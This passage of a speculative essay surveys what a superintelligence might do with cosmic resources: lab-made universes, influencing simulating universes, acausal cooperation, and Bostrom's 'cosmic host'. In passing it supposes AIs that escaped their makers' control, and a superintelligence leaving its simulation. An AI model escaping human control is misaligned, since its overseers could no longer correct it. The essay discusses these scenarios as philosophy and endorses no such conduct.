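The inward turn is therefore a plausible choice for a mind that values speed and unity and can get all the fuel and safety it needs nearby. Smart makes the much stronger claim that every mature civilisation turns inward. Sandberg and colleagues object that one unusual civilisation, or one group within it, is enough to prove any prediction of this kind wrong. If 10,000 civilisations each had a 99.9 per cent chance of turning inward, the chance that all of them would do so is about one in 22,000, and on average ten would not.

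Smart's reply that developmental failures are rare does not answer this objection, because a failed embryo dies, while a civilisation that failed to turn inward could spread. Cancer would be a closer comparison, since one cell that departs from the body's plan can multiply until it kills the body. Most minds turning inward might be enough to support a prediction about one superintelligence, but to explain why nobody has filled the galaxy, nearly all of them must do so.

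Someone could enforce the convergence by stopping others from expanding. Sandberg and colleagues imagine a sleeping civilisation that leaves machines behind to stop younger ones from launching self-replicating probes, and Ćirković mentions a proposal in which city-states contain any neighbour that tries to build an empire. In either case, the enforcer would have to be able to act around other stars before anyone there launched a probe, which would take much of the same machinery as expansion.

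## Making new universes and travelling to them

In all the options so far, a superintelligence stays in a universe whose stars will burn out. Smart hopes that black holes produce new universes, and since the 1980s physicists have studied whether someone could make a universe on purpose. If making one took little matter, a superintelligence that wanted more worlds might not need distant galaxies.

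### How a speck could become a universe

The idea comes from inflation, the theory that the very early universe expanded enormously in a tiny fraction of a second. Alan Guth, in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling*, explains that the only ingredient needed is a small region of false vacuum. In a false vacuum, a field is stuck above its lowest possible energy, like a ball in a hollow high on a hillside.

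Guth imagines a cylinder full of false vacuum, closed by a piston. Pulling the piston out makes room for more false vacuum, and each new cubic centimetre holds as much energy as the old ones. That energy has to come from whoever is pulling, so the false vacuum must pull the piston inward, which means its pressure is negative. If its density is ρ, its pressure is p = −ρc². In general relativity the strength of gravity depends on ρ + 3p/c², which here is −2ρ. Gravity inside a region of false vacuum is therefore repulsive, and the region keeps doubling in size.

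A very small bubble of false vacuum does not grow like this, because the higher pressure outside crushes it. To inflate, it needs a mass of at least about

$$M=\frac{4\pi}{3}\rho\left(\frac{c}{\chi}\right)^3=\frac{c^3}{2G\chi},\qquad \chi=\sqrt{\frac{8\pi G\rho}{3}},$$

where G is the gravitational constant and χ is the rate of the exponential expansion. Guth works with an energy scale of 10¹⁴ GeV, which is typical of theories that unify the forces of nature. (One GeV is slightly more than the energy in the mass of a proton.) At that scale he puts the mass at about 10 kilograms, in a ball about 10⁻²⁴ centimetres wide.

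Ten kilograms of matter is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁷ joules, about a thousandth of the energy needed to launch one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 15-tonne probes. The difficulty is reaching the required density of about 10⁷⁵ grams per cubic centimetre, which is about 10⁶⁰ times that of an atomic nucleus. Guth thinks this is far beyond any foreseeable technology, and asks only whether the laws of physics would allow it.

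1. The maker produces a speck of false vacuum that is heavy enough to inflate.
2. The speck creates new space as it grows. It swells like a blister on a rubber sheet, while the sheet itself stays where it is.
3. People in the laboratory see only a tiny black hole, because the blister lies behind its horizon.
4. The neck between the blister and the sheet closes, and the blister becomes a separate universe.
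5. The false vacuum decays into hot particles, and the new universe develops much as ours did after the Big Bang.

In the second step, the bubble expands even though the pressure outside pushes its wall towards the false vacuum. On a flat sheet this push would shrink the bubble. But on the far side of the blister's neck, circles around the neck get longer towards the false vacuum, so the same push makes the wall expand. The process also conserves energy, because gravitational energy is negative and cancels the energy of the new matter.

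McCabe (2018), in *How to create a universe*, qualifies the fourth step. Whether the two spaces have separated yet depends on how one divides spacetime into moments, and spacetime as a whole stays connected. However, once the new universe has begun to inflate, no signal can pass between it and the laboratory.

The black hole might destroy the laboratory, although the new universe would not swallow it. By the standard formula, a 10-kilogram black hole evaporates in less than a trillionth of a second, releasing as much energy as about 200 million tonnes of TNT. A maker who could capture that energy would recover most of what it had put in.

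### The missing singularity

In the simplest calculation, a bubble that grows into a universe starts from a singularity, where density becomes infinite and the equations fail. Farhi and Guth (1987) proved in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory* that every spherical bubble that outgrows the critical size in otherwise flat space must have started from one. They used Roger Penrose's theorem that matter collapsing fast enough must end in a singularity. Applied backwards in time, the theorem implies that anything expanding fast enough must have begun in one. An inflating bubble expands that fast, since it contains spheres from which even light aimed at the centre ends up further out.

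The Big Bang may have begun with a singularity, but Guth notes that none seem to be available today. The theorem has two gaps. It doesn't cover bubbles that are far from spherical, though Farhi and Guth doubt that an odd shape would help. It also assumes that a light ray never meets negative energy. Quantum theory permits exceptions, but nobody knows whether one could cover a large enough region.

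Farhi, Guth and Guven (1990), in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory*, looked for a quantum way round the obstacle. A bubble below the critical mass needs no singularity. It grows to a maximum size and would normally collapse, but in quantum mechanics it might tunnel, that is, jump through an energy barrier that it cannot climb, and reappear as a larger bubble of the same mass. The larger bubble would then inflate. Guth gives the rough probability as

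$$P\sim e^{-I},\qquad I\approx\frac{c^5}{\hbar G\chi^2}.$$

Putting different energy scales into the two formulas shows how much depends on them.

| Energy scale | Smallest mass that inflates | Exponent I |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ GeV | 56 kilograms | 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10¹⁶ GeV | 6 grams | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 10¹⁸ GeV | 0.6 milligrams | 2,600 |
| 10¹⁹ GeV | 6 micrograms | 0.3 |

Guth says the probability at the scale in the first row is zero for laboratory purposes. It becomes reasonable only near the Planck scale, about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ GeV, where the approximation behind the formula is no longer reliable. Calculating the probability there would require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists do not have.

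The formula is a conjecture. A tunnelling calculation normally needs a smooth geometry connecting the states before and after the jump, and Farhi, Guth and Guven found none. They instead used an object they call a "pseudomanifold" and assumed it gives the right answer. Willy Fischler, Daniel Morgan and Joseph Polchinski reached the same result by another method, which gives the formula some support. But both groups studied perfectly spherical bubbles, and later calculations showed that in many small bubbles, any slight dent grows.

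### Heat and monopoles

In 1991 Andrei Linde, in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation*, raised two further objections to the tunnelling route. The calculations treat the wall of the bubble as extremely thin, and he knew of no case in the standard versions of inflation where this approximation works. He also doubted that anyone could make the starting bubble. The only known method is to heat a region until the field changes state, and in realistic models the hot gas then has much more energy than the false vacuum. A bubble full of hot gas would behave quite differently from the empty one in the calculations.

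Linde's own approach relies on random quantum fluctuations, which very occasionally add up to a region large and uniform enough to inflate. Heating the region makes this more likely, up to the point where the heat itself prevents inflation. In one simple model the best achievable probability is about

$$P_{\max}\sim\exp\left(-\frac{C\pi^2}{\lambda^{3/4}}\right),$$

where λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself and C is an unknown number close to 1. If C is exactly 1, the chance is about one in 19,000 when λ is 1, and about one in 10¹³⁵ when λ is 0.01. Even the better case requires a temperature near 10³² degrees. Linde also admits that a region might start inflating too early and push away the fluctuations that were still building it up, which would make the true probability lower.

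*Child Universes in the Laboratory* (Ansoldi and Guendelman, 2006) reviews two proposals that need no tunnelling. Both use magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole, north or south. In one, two monopoles too weak to inflate merge into one that is strong enough. In the other, by Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues, a shell of matter collapses onto a stable monopole, which starts to inflate when its mass exceeds its charge in suitable units.

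The second proposal does not require the experimenter to find a singularity before starting. Spacetime around a charged black hole has a more complicated structure than around an uncharged one. This structure puts a singularity in the new universe's past but not in the experimenter's.

Neither proposal is complete. In *Solitons as Key Parts to Produce a Universe in the Laboratory*, Ansoldi and Guendelman (2006) describe the analysis of the merger as mainly qualitative. They also want Sakai's calculation extended to all values of mass and charge, to show whether the starting monopole is generally stable. In some of these models, the singularity is not hidden behind a horizon, so it is unclear what follows from any given starting conditions.

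Nobody has found a monopole either, though a team at the Large Hadron Collider is looking for one, according to *From Black Holes to Baby Universes* (Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman, 2018). The paper also reports a claim that accelerators planned for the coming decades might reach the necessary energies. That would require gravity to be far stronger at tiny distances than at ordinary ones, as some versions of string theory predict. If it isn't, today's largest collider falls short of even Guth's 10¹⁴ GeV by a factor of nearly ten billion.

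### Results from 2025 and 2026

Brady, Baumgarte and Clough (2026) clarified the starting conditions in *Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes*. They simulated a small patch of high-energy field surrounded by space that becomes flat and empty further out, like the space around a laboratory experiment. Earlier simulations had mostly used a space that closes on itself or repeats, which restricts how the patch can curve. The new simulations confirmed an older finding that the patch must be several times wider than a length set by its energy density. At Guth's density, that length is a few times 10⁻²⁴ centimetres. The researchers could also follow black holes forming and baby universes pinching off.

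Brady and colleagues start their simulations with the patch already in place, so the simulations show what a maker would have to produce but not how. They also assume perfect spherical symmetry. They still cite the old result that false-vacuum bubbles, which are closely related, can't expand without a past singularity, negative energy or tunnelling.

*Birth of Inflationary Universes via Wineglass Wormholes and their No-Boundary Relatives* (Lavrelashvili and Lehners, 2026) studies a different kind of tunnelling, in which an expanding universe appears from flat space. The geometry that describes this tunnelling is shaped like a wineglass, with our space as the base, the new universe at the rim of the bowl and a thin stem between them. In older solutions of this kind, the new universe collapsed almost at once. Adding another field makes the new universe expand instead, from a starting size slightly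 larger than inflation requires.

The stem depends on a charge, carried by either a magnetic field or a hypothetical field called an axion. With less charge, the stem is thinner and the new universe inflates for longer. At zero charge the stem vanishes, and the solution describes a universe that appears from nothing and a separate flat space with no connection to it. It is hard to see how anybody in the flat space could have caused that universe, so the solutions with the most inflation seem to be the ones a maker could do least to bring about.

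Lavrelashvili and Lehners assume that a suitable field for inflation exists. They also note that observations of the Big Bang's afterglow limit our universe's inflation rate to at most about 1/100,000 of the Planck scale. With that rate, the exponent in Guth's formula is at least ten billion. Copying our Big Bang by his tunnelling route is therefore hopeless, and anyone trying to make a universe this way would need a false vacuum of much higher energy, which may not exist.

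Baby universes may also form naturally. *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025) deals with domain walls, thin sheets between regions where a field has settled into different states. An outside observer would see such a wall collapse into a black hole, while an observer inside would see an inflating universe. The wormhole connecting the two would then pinch off. *Can we live in a baby universe* (2025) estimates how likely it is that we live in one that formed when part of an earlier universe was late to leave a false vacuum. Both scenarios depend on unconfirmed physics, and a maker might not be able to repeat today a process that occurred naturally in a young universe.

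### What the maker could put in or get out

Linde doubts that a new universe would be useful to its maker. The maker couldn't draw energy from it, and couldn't enter it because it would be microscopic and extremely dense at first, and later cut off from our universe. The black hole of a 10-kilogram universe would be tens of billions of times smaller than a proton. In Sakai's version, the experimenter would have to enter the black hole just to see whether anything had happened.

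The maker might be able to detect a faint sign of the new universe from outside. Black holes slowly give off Hawking radiation, and Ansoldi and Guendelman cite a calculation in which a baby universe inside a black hole would change that radiation. At best, the maker would learn that the universe exists, but not whether it contained stars or observers.

The maker could influence the new universe only at the start. McCabe lists what it takes to specify a universe, including the number of dimensions, the forces and their strengths, the particles and their masses, and the initial conditions. Ansoldi and Guendelman suggest that different ways of making a universe might lead to different forces and strengths. But nobody has worked out which method would give which result, so a maker that wanted a universe with life might have to guess.

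Linde considers whether the maker of a new universe could leave a message in it. Writing the message on the universe's surface would not work, because inflation would stretch it until the inhabitants lived in the corner of a single letter. Inflation removes nearly every trace of the starting conditions, but not necessarily the choice of vacuum state, which fixes the particle masses and the strengths of the forces. The maker could therefore encode a message in the laws of physics, for physicists in the new universe to read.

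This works only if the underlying theory allows a huge number of vacuum states. An often-quoted estimate for string theory is 10⁵⁰⁰. Choosing one of these would convey

$$\log_2 10^{500}\approx 1{,}660\ \text{bits},$$

enough for about 200 letters of ordinary text. The maker would have to be able to select exactly the state it wanted. It would also have to start inflation at a fairly low energy, because at high energies inflation goes on producing regions in every possible state, and the message would be lost among them. That conflicts with the need for high energy in the first place. Stephen Hsu and Anthony Zee later proposed the afterglow of the new universe's Big Bang as the place for a message, which the maker would likewise set through the laws of physics.

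Jaume Garriga, Viatcheslav Mukhanov, Ken Olum and Alexander Vilenkin considered in 2000 whether a civilisation could instead send a message into a new region that forms by itself. If dark energy stays constant, new inflating regions will occasionally appear by chance in the distant future, and some will eventually contain galaxies. A durable container holding a record of the civilisation, or even a machine for rebuilding something like it, might survive into one of these regions. But black holes would also appear by chance, far more often, and one would almost certainly swallow any one container first. A sender would therefore need an enormous number of containers, and so an enormous amount of matter.

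### Wormholes and other branches

The maker of a universe could enter it if the wormhole connecting the two universes stayed open, but in Guth's picture the wormhole closes too quickly for anything to cross. Ansoldi and colleagues note that a wormhole travellers could use would need exotic matter with negative energy to hold it open, and that there is no evidence that wormholes exist.

*Local Expansion Mechanisms for Quantum-Scale Wormholes* (2025) describes how an advanced civilisation might enlarge a microscopic wormhole by surrounding it with a bubble of inflating space, leaving the space outside unchanged. This is a toy model, and it assumes that quantum processes have already produced the wormhole. Even a large, stable wormhole could lead to another part of our own universe rather than a different one.

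Standard quantum mechanics is linear, so each branch evolves as if the others were absent and no signals can pass between them. Steven Weinberg proposed a slightly non-linear version, and Polchinski showed in 1991 that it would allow either faster-than-light signals or communication between branches. In 2022, David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran proposed another version that rules out faster-than-light signals but still allows messages between branches. Experiments have so far found no sign of the non-linearity it requires. Such a channel would carry only information, so an agent could learn from its counterparts in other branches but could not take their matter.

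### Whom a new universe would satisfy

Creating a new universe would suit an agent that wants more worlds to exist and doesn't mind who lives in them, or an artist who accepts never seeing the finished work. It would be almost useless to an agent that wants to make paperclips, because the agent couldn't send machines into the new universe or count the paperclips made there. Sending probes to other galaxies would serve that agent far better, since the probes can carry its instructions.

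An agent that wants its descendants to outlast the stars would get part of what it wants. With luck, the new universe would produce living beings who might read a 200-letter greeting in their physics, but they would inherit nothing else. That might satisfy someone who hopes there will always be intelligent life somewhere, but not someone who wants a particular culture or family to survive.

Even an agent that simply wants more universes might see no need to make one. Guth thinks that inflation, however it began, has probably produced an infinite number of isolated universes, and adding one would not make that number larger. The agent would still have a reason to act if it cared about what it had made itself, or if it doubted the theory.

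If making a universe takes little matter, an agent that wants a limited number of universes, or only wants universe-making to continue, has no reason to expand. Suppose that some new universes produce makers of their own, who make more universes, and that each line of descent has a 50 per cent chance of dying out. If the lines are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about one in a million with twenty universes. At Guth's figure of 10 kilograms each, these would take 200 kilograms of matter. But since the maker can't check how its universes turn out, it might keep making more to be safe, as Bostrom's agent keeps counting its 32 paperclips.

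An agent that wants as many universes as possible would still expand. If making each universe takes 10 kilograms of matter, the Sun contains enough for 2 × 10²⁹ of them, and another star like it would provide enough for the same number. If the agent could recover the energy of each black hole, matter would no longer limit the total, but more stars would still let it run more laboratories at once.

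Stars would help much less if the problem were a low chance of success. With a probability of e⁻ᴵ, the agent needs about eᴵ attempts. If each attempt used up a tenth of a milligram, the mass of the Sun would pay for 2 × 10³⁷ attempts, enough to overcome an exponent of about 86. The reachable universe has around 2 × 10²¹ stars, if each galaxy has a hundred billion, and using all of them would raise this only by

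$$\ln(2\times10^{21})\approx 49.$$

Collecting every star would therefore determine whether the agent gets its first universe only if the exponent were between about 86 and 135. At 10¹⁸ GeV, the exponent is already 2,600, far above that range.

The equipment needed to make a universe could be a stronger reason to expand. Near the Planck scale, a universe needs only micrograms of matter, but the equipment has to reach the Planck energy. An accelerator that gained 100 million volts per metre, about the best that conventional designs aim for, would have to be roughly 13,000 light years long to give one particle that much energy. Plasma accelerators have achieved about a thousand times that gain over short distances, which would reduce the length to 13 light years. Unless a superintelligence found a more compact method, it would have to settle several star systems before making its first universe.

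## Influencing other universes without travelling to them

A superintelligence that creates a universe can influence it only at the start, but it might have more effect on universes that already exist. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that influencing a richer universe from within ours could be worth far more than expanding throughout ours.

### Universes that run ours

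Dai's argument is mainly for people who want to maximise total well-being. In an earlier post he guessed that our universe can support about 10¹²⁰ computer operations before it runs down. Universes with other laws of physics might allow immeasurably more. The physicist Max Tegmark proposes that every mathematical structure exists. If Tegmark is right, Dai thinks many computers across the multiverse are probably simulating our universe, some of them in much richer universes. Bostrom's better-known simulation argument concerns advanced civilisations that simulate their own ancestors, and their universe would presumably be no richer than ours.

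Dai describes three broad ways a superintelligence could affect such a universe. It might find its own way out of the simulation, or the simulators might let it out because they care about it or want company. Beings elsewhere might also work out what it will decide, even without simulating it, and act on the answer. A simulated mind is a program, so it could leave if something copied it to another machine. The simulated galaxies would stay behind, and conquering them would help only if the superintelligence needed their computing power to plan its exit.

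Dai suggests that a superintelligence use some of this universe's resources to search for richer universes that its decisions affect, but he does not say what fraction. One commenter thought most people would accept spending the energy of one unused star on philosophical calculations, but fewer would accept spending 99.99 per cent of the energy in every reachable galaxy for reasons no human could understand.

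Another worry is that our world may be simulated inside a similar world, which is itself simulated inside another, and so on for many levels. Leaving one simulation would then bring a mind no closer to great wealth. Dai replied that some rich universes would also be simulating ours directly. He added that a superintelligence could wait for a duller period of history, which fewer simulators would bother to run.

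The plan resembles Pascal's mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that it seems to outweigh its tiny probability. Dai is unsure whether the comparison holds. For now, he asks people only to get into a position to work out what is right, not to act on the plan. He worries that working out what is right will be hard, since no experiment could correct a mistake about other universes.

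Simulations also matter to an agent that never tries to leave. If many computers are running our world, anything the agent does here happens many times. *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* asks in its epigraph whether controlling structures that exist many times is worth more than a tiny chance of controlling everything. Suppose every simulation stops before the agent's probes reach other stars, and the agent adds up value across all the copies. A home project worth one star then happens in every copy, while the galaxies exist only in the original. With 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach, the home project is worth more than expanding only if there are more than about 2 × 10²¹ copies. Even then, the agent could do both unless launching probes took something away from the project.

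### How much a larger universe should count

Commenters on Dai's post questioned whether larger universes deserve so much weight. One suggested that all observers everywhere may share a fixed total weight, with universes that have simple laws getting more of it. In that case, if our universe had a millionth of the total, all the others together could matter at most a million times as much, however large they were.

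Another commenter thought that uncertainty about ethics should shrink the ratio further. Suppose an agent gives a 90 per cent chance to a theory on which a richer universe matters 1,000 times as much as ours, and a 10 per cent chance to one on which the two matter equally. If the agent fixes the value of our universe at 1, the expected value of the richer one is about 900. If it fixes the value of the richer universe at 1, the expected value of ours is about 0.1, which makes the richer one only about ten times as important. Neither theory determines which value the agent should fix. The commenter concluded that an agent this uncertain should not multiply by 100.

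Dai replied with a thought experiment in which our universe has a 50 per cent chance of supporting 10¹²⁰ operations and a 50 per cent chance of supporting ten to the power of 10¹²⁰. He thought that more than 80 per cent of the part of him that cares about wasted resources would consider the second case at least 100 times better. The commenter put his own figure at 50 or 60 per cent. Neither had an argument that could settle the difference, and a superintelligence might have to make the same kind of judgement.

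### Two agents who cannot communicate

Superintelligences in separate universes could cooperate even if neither lives in a simulation. Suppose two of them face the same choice. One wants sculptures, the other wants theorems, and each cares about what exists in both universes. Each can use all its matter for its own aim and produce 10 units of what it wants, or compromise and produce 8 units of what it wants and 6 of what the other wants. If both compromise, each gets 14 units across the two universes instead of 10. The total rises because the last tonnes of matter in a universe add little to an aim that already has plenty there, but a lot to one that has nothing there yet.

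| | The other agent compromises | The other agent does not |
|---|---|---|
| This agent compromises | 14 | 8 |
| This agent does not | 16 | 10 |

The table shows how much this agent gets of what it wants. Refusing to compromise yields 2 more whatever the other agent does. Causal decision theory, which in its standard form tells an agent to choose the action with the best effects, therefore recommends refusing. If both agents follow it, each gets 10, although each would have got 14 if both had compromised.

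Suppose the two are running the same program on equivalent inputs. They will make the same choice, so neither can get 16 or 8. Each will get 14 if both compromise, or 10 if neither does. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, which here is compromise. This is acausal cooperation, in which neither agent causes the other to do anything, but each acts on what its choice implies about the other's.

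The agents need not be identical. Let d be how much more likely the other is to compromise if this one does. Compromising costs 2 units and brings 6d on average, so it pays if

$$6d>2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d>\tfrac13.$$

A causal decision theorist would object that the other agent's choice does not depend on this one, so the agent is giving up 2 units for good news it did not cause. Defenders of compromise reply that agents who reason this way reliably get 10 when they meet their copies. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and a superintelligence could follow either theory, depending on how its makers built it and what it later concluded.

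### From two agents to a multiverse

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies this reasoning to civilisations that can never meet. He adapts a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who called the idea superrationality. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, whether to take $5 or give $2 to everybody else. Each gets $5 if all take and $38 if all give. If their choices are perfectly correlated, giving earns each player more than taking when there are four or more players. With twenty, a player can expect to earn more by giving if their choice shifts the probability of each of the others giving by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

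With more players, a weaker correlation between them is enough to justify cooperation, and a multiverse might contain an enormous number of players. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" broadly, to include a single universe large enough to contain many agents. He imagines an agent that wants only to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. It can do 1 unit more for its own aim, or 100 units for agents who value art, science and happy societies. Elsewhere, an agent that loves art has all the art it could want and is surrounded by misery it could easily relieve. If the two think alike, the first agent has reason to help the art lover's aims, because doing so makes it more likely that the art lover will relieve the misery.

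Oesterheld argues that, to get the full benefit, every participant should maximise the same weighted sum of all the participants' aims. They need not be able to help each other directly. Suppose A can help only B, B only C, and C only A. If A helps B, that is evidence that C, who faces the same kind of choice, will help A.

A large number of agents does not guarantee that compromise pays, because an agent's choice is also evidence about those who share its aims. Suppose a vast population is evenly divided among 100 aims. Each agent can make 1 unit for its own aim, or 3 units divided equally among all of them, so that each aim gets 0.03. If our agent compromises, it becomes likelier that agents with its aim will do so too, and each of them that does costs its aim 0.97. It also becomes likelier that the others will, and each of those gives its aim 0.03. There are 99 times as many of them. Let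 s be the correlation with agents who share the aim and d the correlation with those who do not. Compromise pays if

$$99\times0.03\,d>0.97\,s,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d>0.33\,s.$$

The size of the population cancels out, so the argument depends on whether agents with other aims think enough like ours, which nobody has measured. A mind's aims and its way of reasoning may come from the same training or evolutionary history, in which case minds with different aims may also decide differently.

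The agent also has to know what others want. Oesterheld thinks that evolution and the study of cultures offer at least weak evidence of this. That evidence would be less useful for machines whose makers gave them a goal by accident. If he is right that superrationality has few implications for dealings on Earth, everyday life offers little chance to test it. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which published his paper, lists later research on the idea, but according to its *Overview*, the idea is not currently one of its priorities.

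### The cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft in outline form, Bostrom (2024) considers how a superintelligence should behave if far more powerful agents exist elsewhere. He calls them the "cosmic host", meaning the entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, simulators, other superintelligences or gods. He thinks a host probably exists because there are several ways it could. Space may be infinite and contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, there may be many universes, or somebody may be simulating us.

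The host could influence places it cannot reach. Suppose it can predict what our superintelligence will do with the Milky Way, and our superintelligence cares about something in the host's territory. The host can provide more of that thing if it predicts that our superintelligence will act in a way the host likes. This gives our superintelligence a reason to act that way, if it can work out what the host is doing. Unlike Oesterheld's cooperation, this relies on prediction and does not require the two to think alike.

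Bostrom suggests that such agents might uphold common norms, either because advanced societies end up wanting similar things or because they coordinate by modelling each other. A newcomer would have a prudential reason to comply if the host's reaction affected its interests. It might also have moral reasons to comply. If everybody else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a strong passenger should not close it just because he can. And the host might know more about morality than we do, as it presumably does about everything else.

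Bostrom wants any superintelligence we build to become a "good cosmic citizen", which would respect the host's norms and might be free to use some of its resources as it liked, though it would not decide how large that share was. A superintelligence fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. Bostrom thinks a merely cooperative one might still be welcome as a trading partner.

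According to a critique from 2026, each step of this argument depends on an earlier one that lacks support. The host's members would have to be rational in a sense we recognise, coordinate over immense distances, and have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Those preferences would have to give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence would have to be able to discover those preferences. The critique notes that octopuses are intelligent in ways that suit their surroundings but never developed anything like our technology. It also cites Sharadin's and Gallow's doubts about instrumental convergence. Advanced civilisations might have no interest in distant places. A rule that exists only because the strongest party can impose it is domination, which gives nobody a moral reason to obey. The critique proposes starting with research on current language models.

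The host may still exist. In an infinite universe, the easier part to believe is that some powerful agents have preferences about distant galaxies. But the same universe would presumably contain some agents who want our galaxies filled and others who want them left alone, and Bostrom allows that the host's members might be in conflict. Unless one set of preferences outweighs the rest, a superintelligence could not work out how to behave just from knowing that these agents exist.

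### Whether to expand for trade or hold back

If agents in other universes want things made, cooperation is a reason to expand. The commenter who debated weights with Dai argued that matter in our universe is worth whatever it can be traded for. An agent with no interest in our galaxies could still collect them to serve other agents' aims, just as a farmer who dislikes turnips will grow them if they sell for a good price. So the commenter thought that caring about other universes changes little in the short run, since one should still avoid wasting this one.

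Trade could lead even an agent with modest goals to expand. An agent that wants one garden in every universe needs only one star in this one. But it could use other stars to make what agents in other universes want, if this made those agents more likely to plant gardens. An agent that cares only about its own garden has no reason to trade and would not expand.

Dai's earlier post describes a trade with the opposite result. Tom wants as much total well-being as possible, and Eve wants money for herself. While they still think our universe might support almost unlimited computation, they make a deal. If it does, Eve gives Tom $100,000, and if it supports only 10¹²⁰ operations, Tom gives Eve his entire $1 million. Tom accepts because money could do much more good in the larger universe. Cosmologists then find that the universe supports only 10¹²⁰ operations, so Tom has to pay. Dai asks whether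 people like Tom should act as if they had made such a deal, and so care less about filling our universe. He admits that they may not accept a debt from a bargain they never made.

Distant agents might also directly prefer restraint, wanting galaxies left wild or room left for younger civilisations. Bostrom thinks the host might prefer newcomers whose goals are easy to satisfy. But if the host consisted mostly of AIs that had escaped their makers' control and shared one resource-hungry goal, it might welcome another such AI that would fill its own galaxies in the same way.

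Suppose the partners who want galaxies used have a total weight of w, and those who want them left alone have 1 − w. If each side's satisfaction is proportional to the number of galaxies treated as it wants, the weighted sum is highest when the heavier side gets its way with all of them. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of that number, the best division gives a share w to the first side and 1 − w to the second. In that case, with w at 0.9, the agent would leave one galaxy in ten alone, though it might still have to send probes there to keep others out.

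To choose between trade and restraint, an agent would have to know whether anyone is simulating it, how strongly its choices correlate with those of agents elsewhere, what those agents want done with our galaxies, and how much each of them counts. Probes could not reach most of these agents, so it would have to rely mainly on reasoning, which takes time. Without nearby rivals, it could wait, because it would lose few galaxies by doing so, and Bostrom doubts that the host would care much about the delay itself.

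A superintelligence could also occupy the galaxies first and leave them unused while it thought. That would protect the resources it might later trade, but it would be a mistake if others objected to the occupation itself. The mistake could not be fully undone, because an order to withdraw sent a few billion years later would never reach the most distant probes.

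## Art, knowledge and contemplation as aims

On one view, a superintelligence that has secured its survival and has all the power it can use still needs something to do with them, and what remains worth doing is creating and understanding things. It can do both even with nobody else around. Neither activity has an obvious end, since finishing one work often suggests another and answering a question usually raises new ones.

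### A maker, a scientist and a philosopher

In *Star Maker*, Stapledon (1937) imagines a creator who makes one universe after another as works of art. *Mature Creating*, near the end of the novel, describes how the creator makes ours. He begins with the climax, a brief period late in cosmic history when the universe awakens as a single mind. He then designs the evolution that leads to it and the physics and geometry that evolution needs. He judges the result good, learns from it, outgrows it and starts again. In one later universe, creatures that face a choice take every possible course, and each course begins a separate history.

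The Star Maker is an artist who loves the creatures of our universe "without pity", because he thinks their limits and struggles give them their value. Some of his later universes contain at least as much suffering as ours. A superintelligence that cared only about art might likewise treat living beings as material for its work.

The Star Maker also doesn't need anyone else's matter, because he draws each universe out of himself. A superintelligence is more like the cosmic mind that awakens inside some of his universes and tries to become aware of everything that exists and to add to it through creative work. In the novel, that mind forms only after minds on many worlds have joined together. *A Dread Mystery, Compelling Adoration* (Canavan, 2016) compares *Star Maker* with the standard plot of galactic science fiction, as the editor Donald Wollheim described it. In that plot, humans explore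 the planets, build an empire among the stars, lose it, build a better one and finally confront their creator. In both, the meeting with the creator comes after expansion.

Stapledon's novels inspired Freeman Dyson, whose 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions* describes mind spreading until it controls the universe. Dyson does not claim to know what it would do then, and writes in a passage reproduced in *Freeman Dyson on Theosis* that we can no more expect to understand its thoughts than a monarch butterfly can understand ours. In a 1993 interview that Horgan recalls in Scientific American, Dyson guessed that it would be a scientist. He was confident that the search for knowledge would never end, because knowledge is infinite.

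Part of Dyson's confidence came from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel. It shows that any consistent list of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some questions about numbers unsettled, and that adding an axiom to settle one leaves others open. Dyson told Horgan that mathematics is "inconsistent" and that physics, being mathematical, probably is too. Gödel's theorem shows that mathematics is incomplete, rather than inconsistent, and it does not follow that the laws of physics go on for ever. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet players do not run out of positions to study. Physicists might finish the list of basic laws and still have endless consequences to work out.

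Even if questions never run out, interesting ones might. For example, there are infinitely many pairs of large numbers to multiply, but few people would consider multiplying them a reason to live for ever. Dyson liked to think that ours is the most interesting of all possible universes, but he called this "just a hope" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2016).

Learning forever would also take energy. In a 1979 paper, Dyson argued that a mind could survive almost indefinitely on a limited store of energy by thinking more and more slowly as the universe cooled. But if dark energy stays constant, the universe will never cool below a certain temperature, so a mind with a limited store of energy could erase only a limited number of bits. A mind that erased nothing would eventually fill its memory and have to stop learning or repeat itself. A mind that wanted to keep learning could therefore always use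 the energy and matter of another star.

In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, part of his *Imaginary Magnitude*, the United States spends $276 billion on computers to plan its wars, but the best of them lose interest in the subject. One tells a congressional committee that political problems are nothing compared with questions about the nature of existence. Another, Honest Annie, stops answering altogether. The Pentagon hands the computer called Golem over to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures to invited scientists. Golem has no interest in power, and the only trait it shares with humans is curiosity. The scientist who introduces the lectures concludes that such machines are no danger to humanity.

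Golem's own lecture casts doubt on that conclusion. Golem explains that a growing mind needs rapidly increasing amounts of energy. At one stage it would need an ocean to cool it, and later its heat would turn the continents into lava. It would have to leave the Earth before then, so it would build itself into a ring around a star and use the star's light for energy. Later it would shrink into something like a neutron star and finally approach a black hole, perhaps to leave the universe. Smart later proposed a similar route. A mind that only wants to think would therefore be harmless to its neighbours only if it left the Earth in time, and it would still take over a star.

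### How curiosity might become a goal

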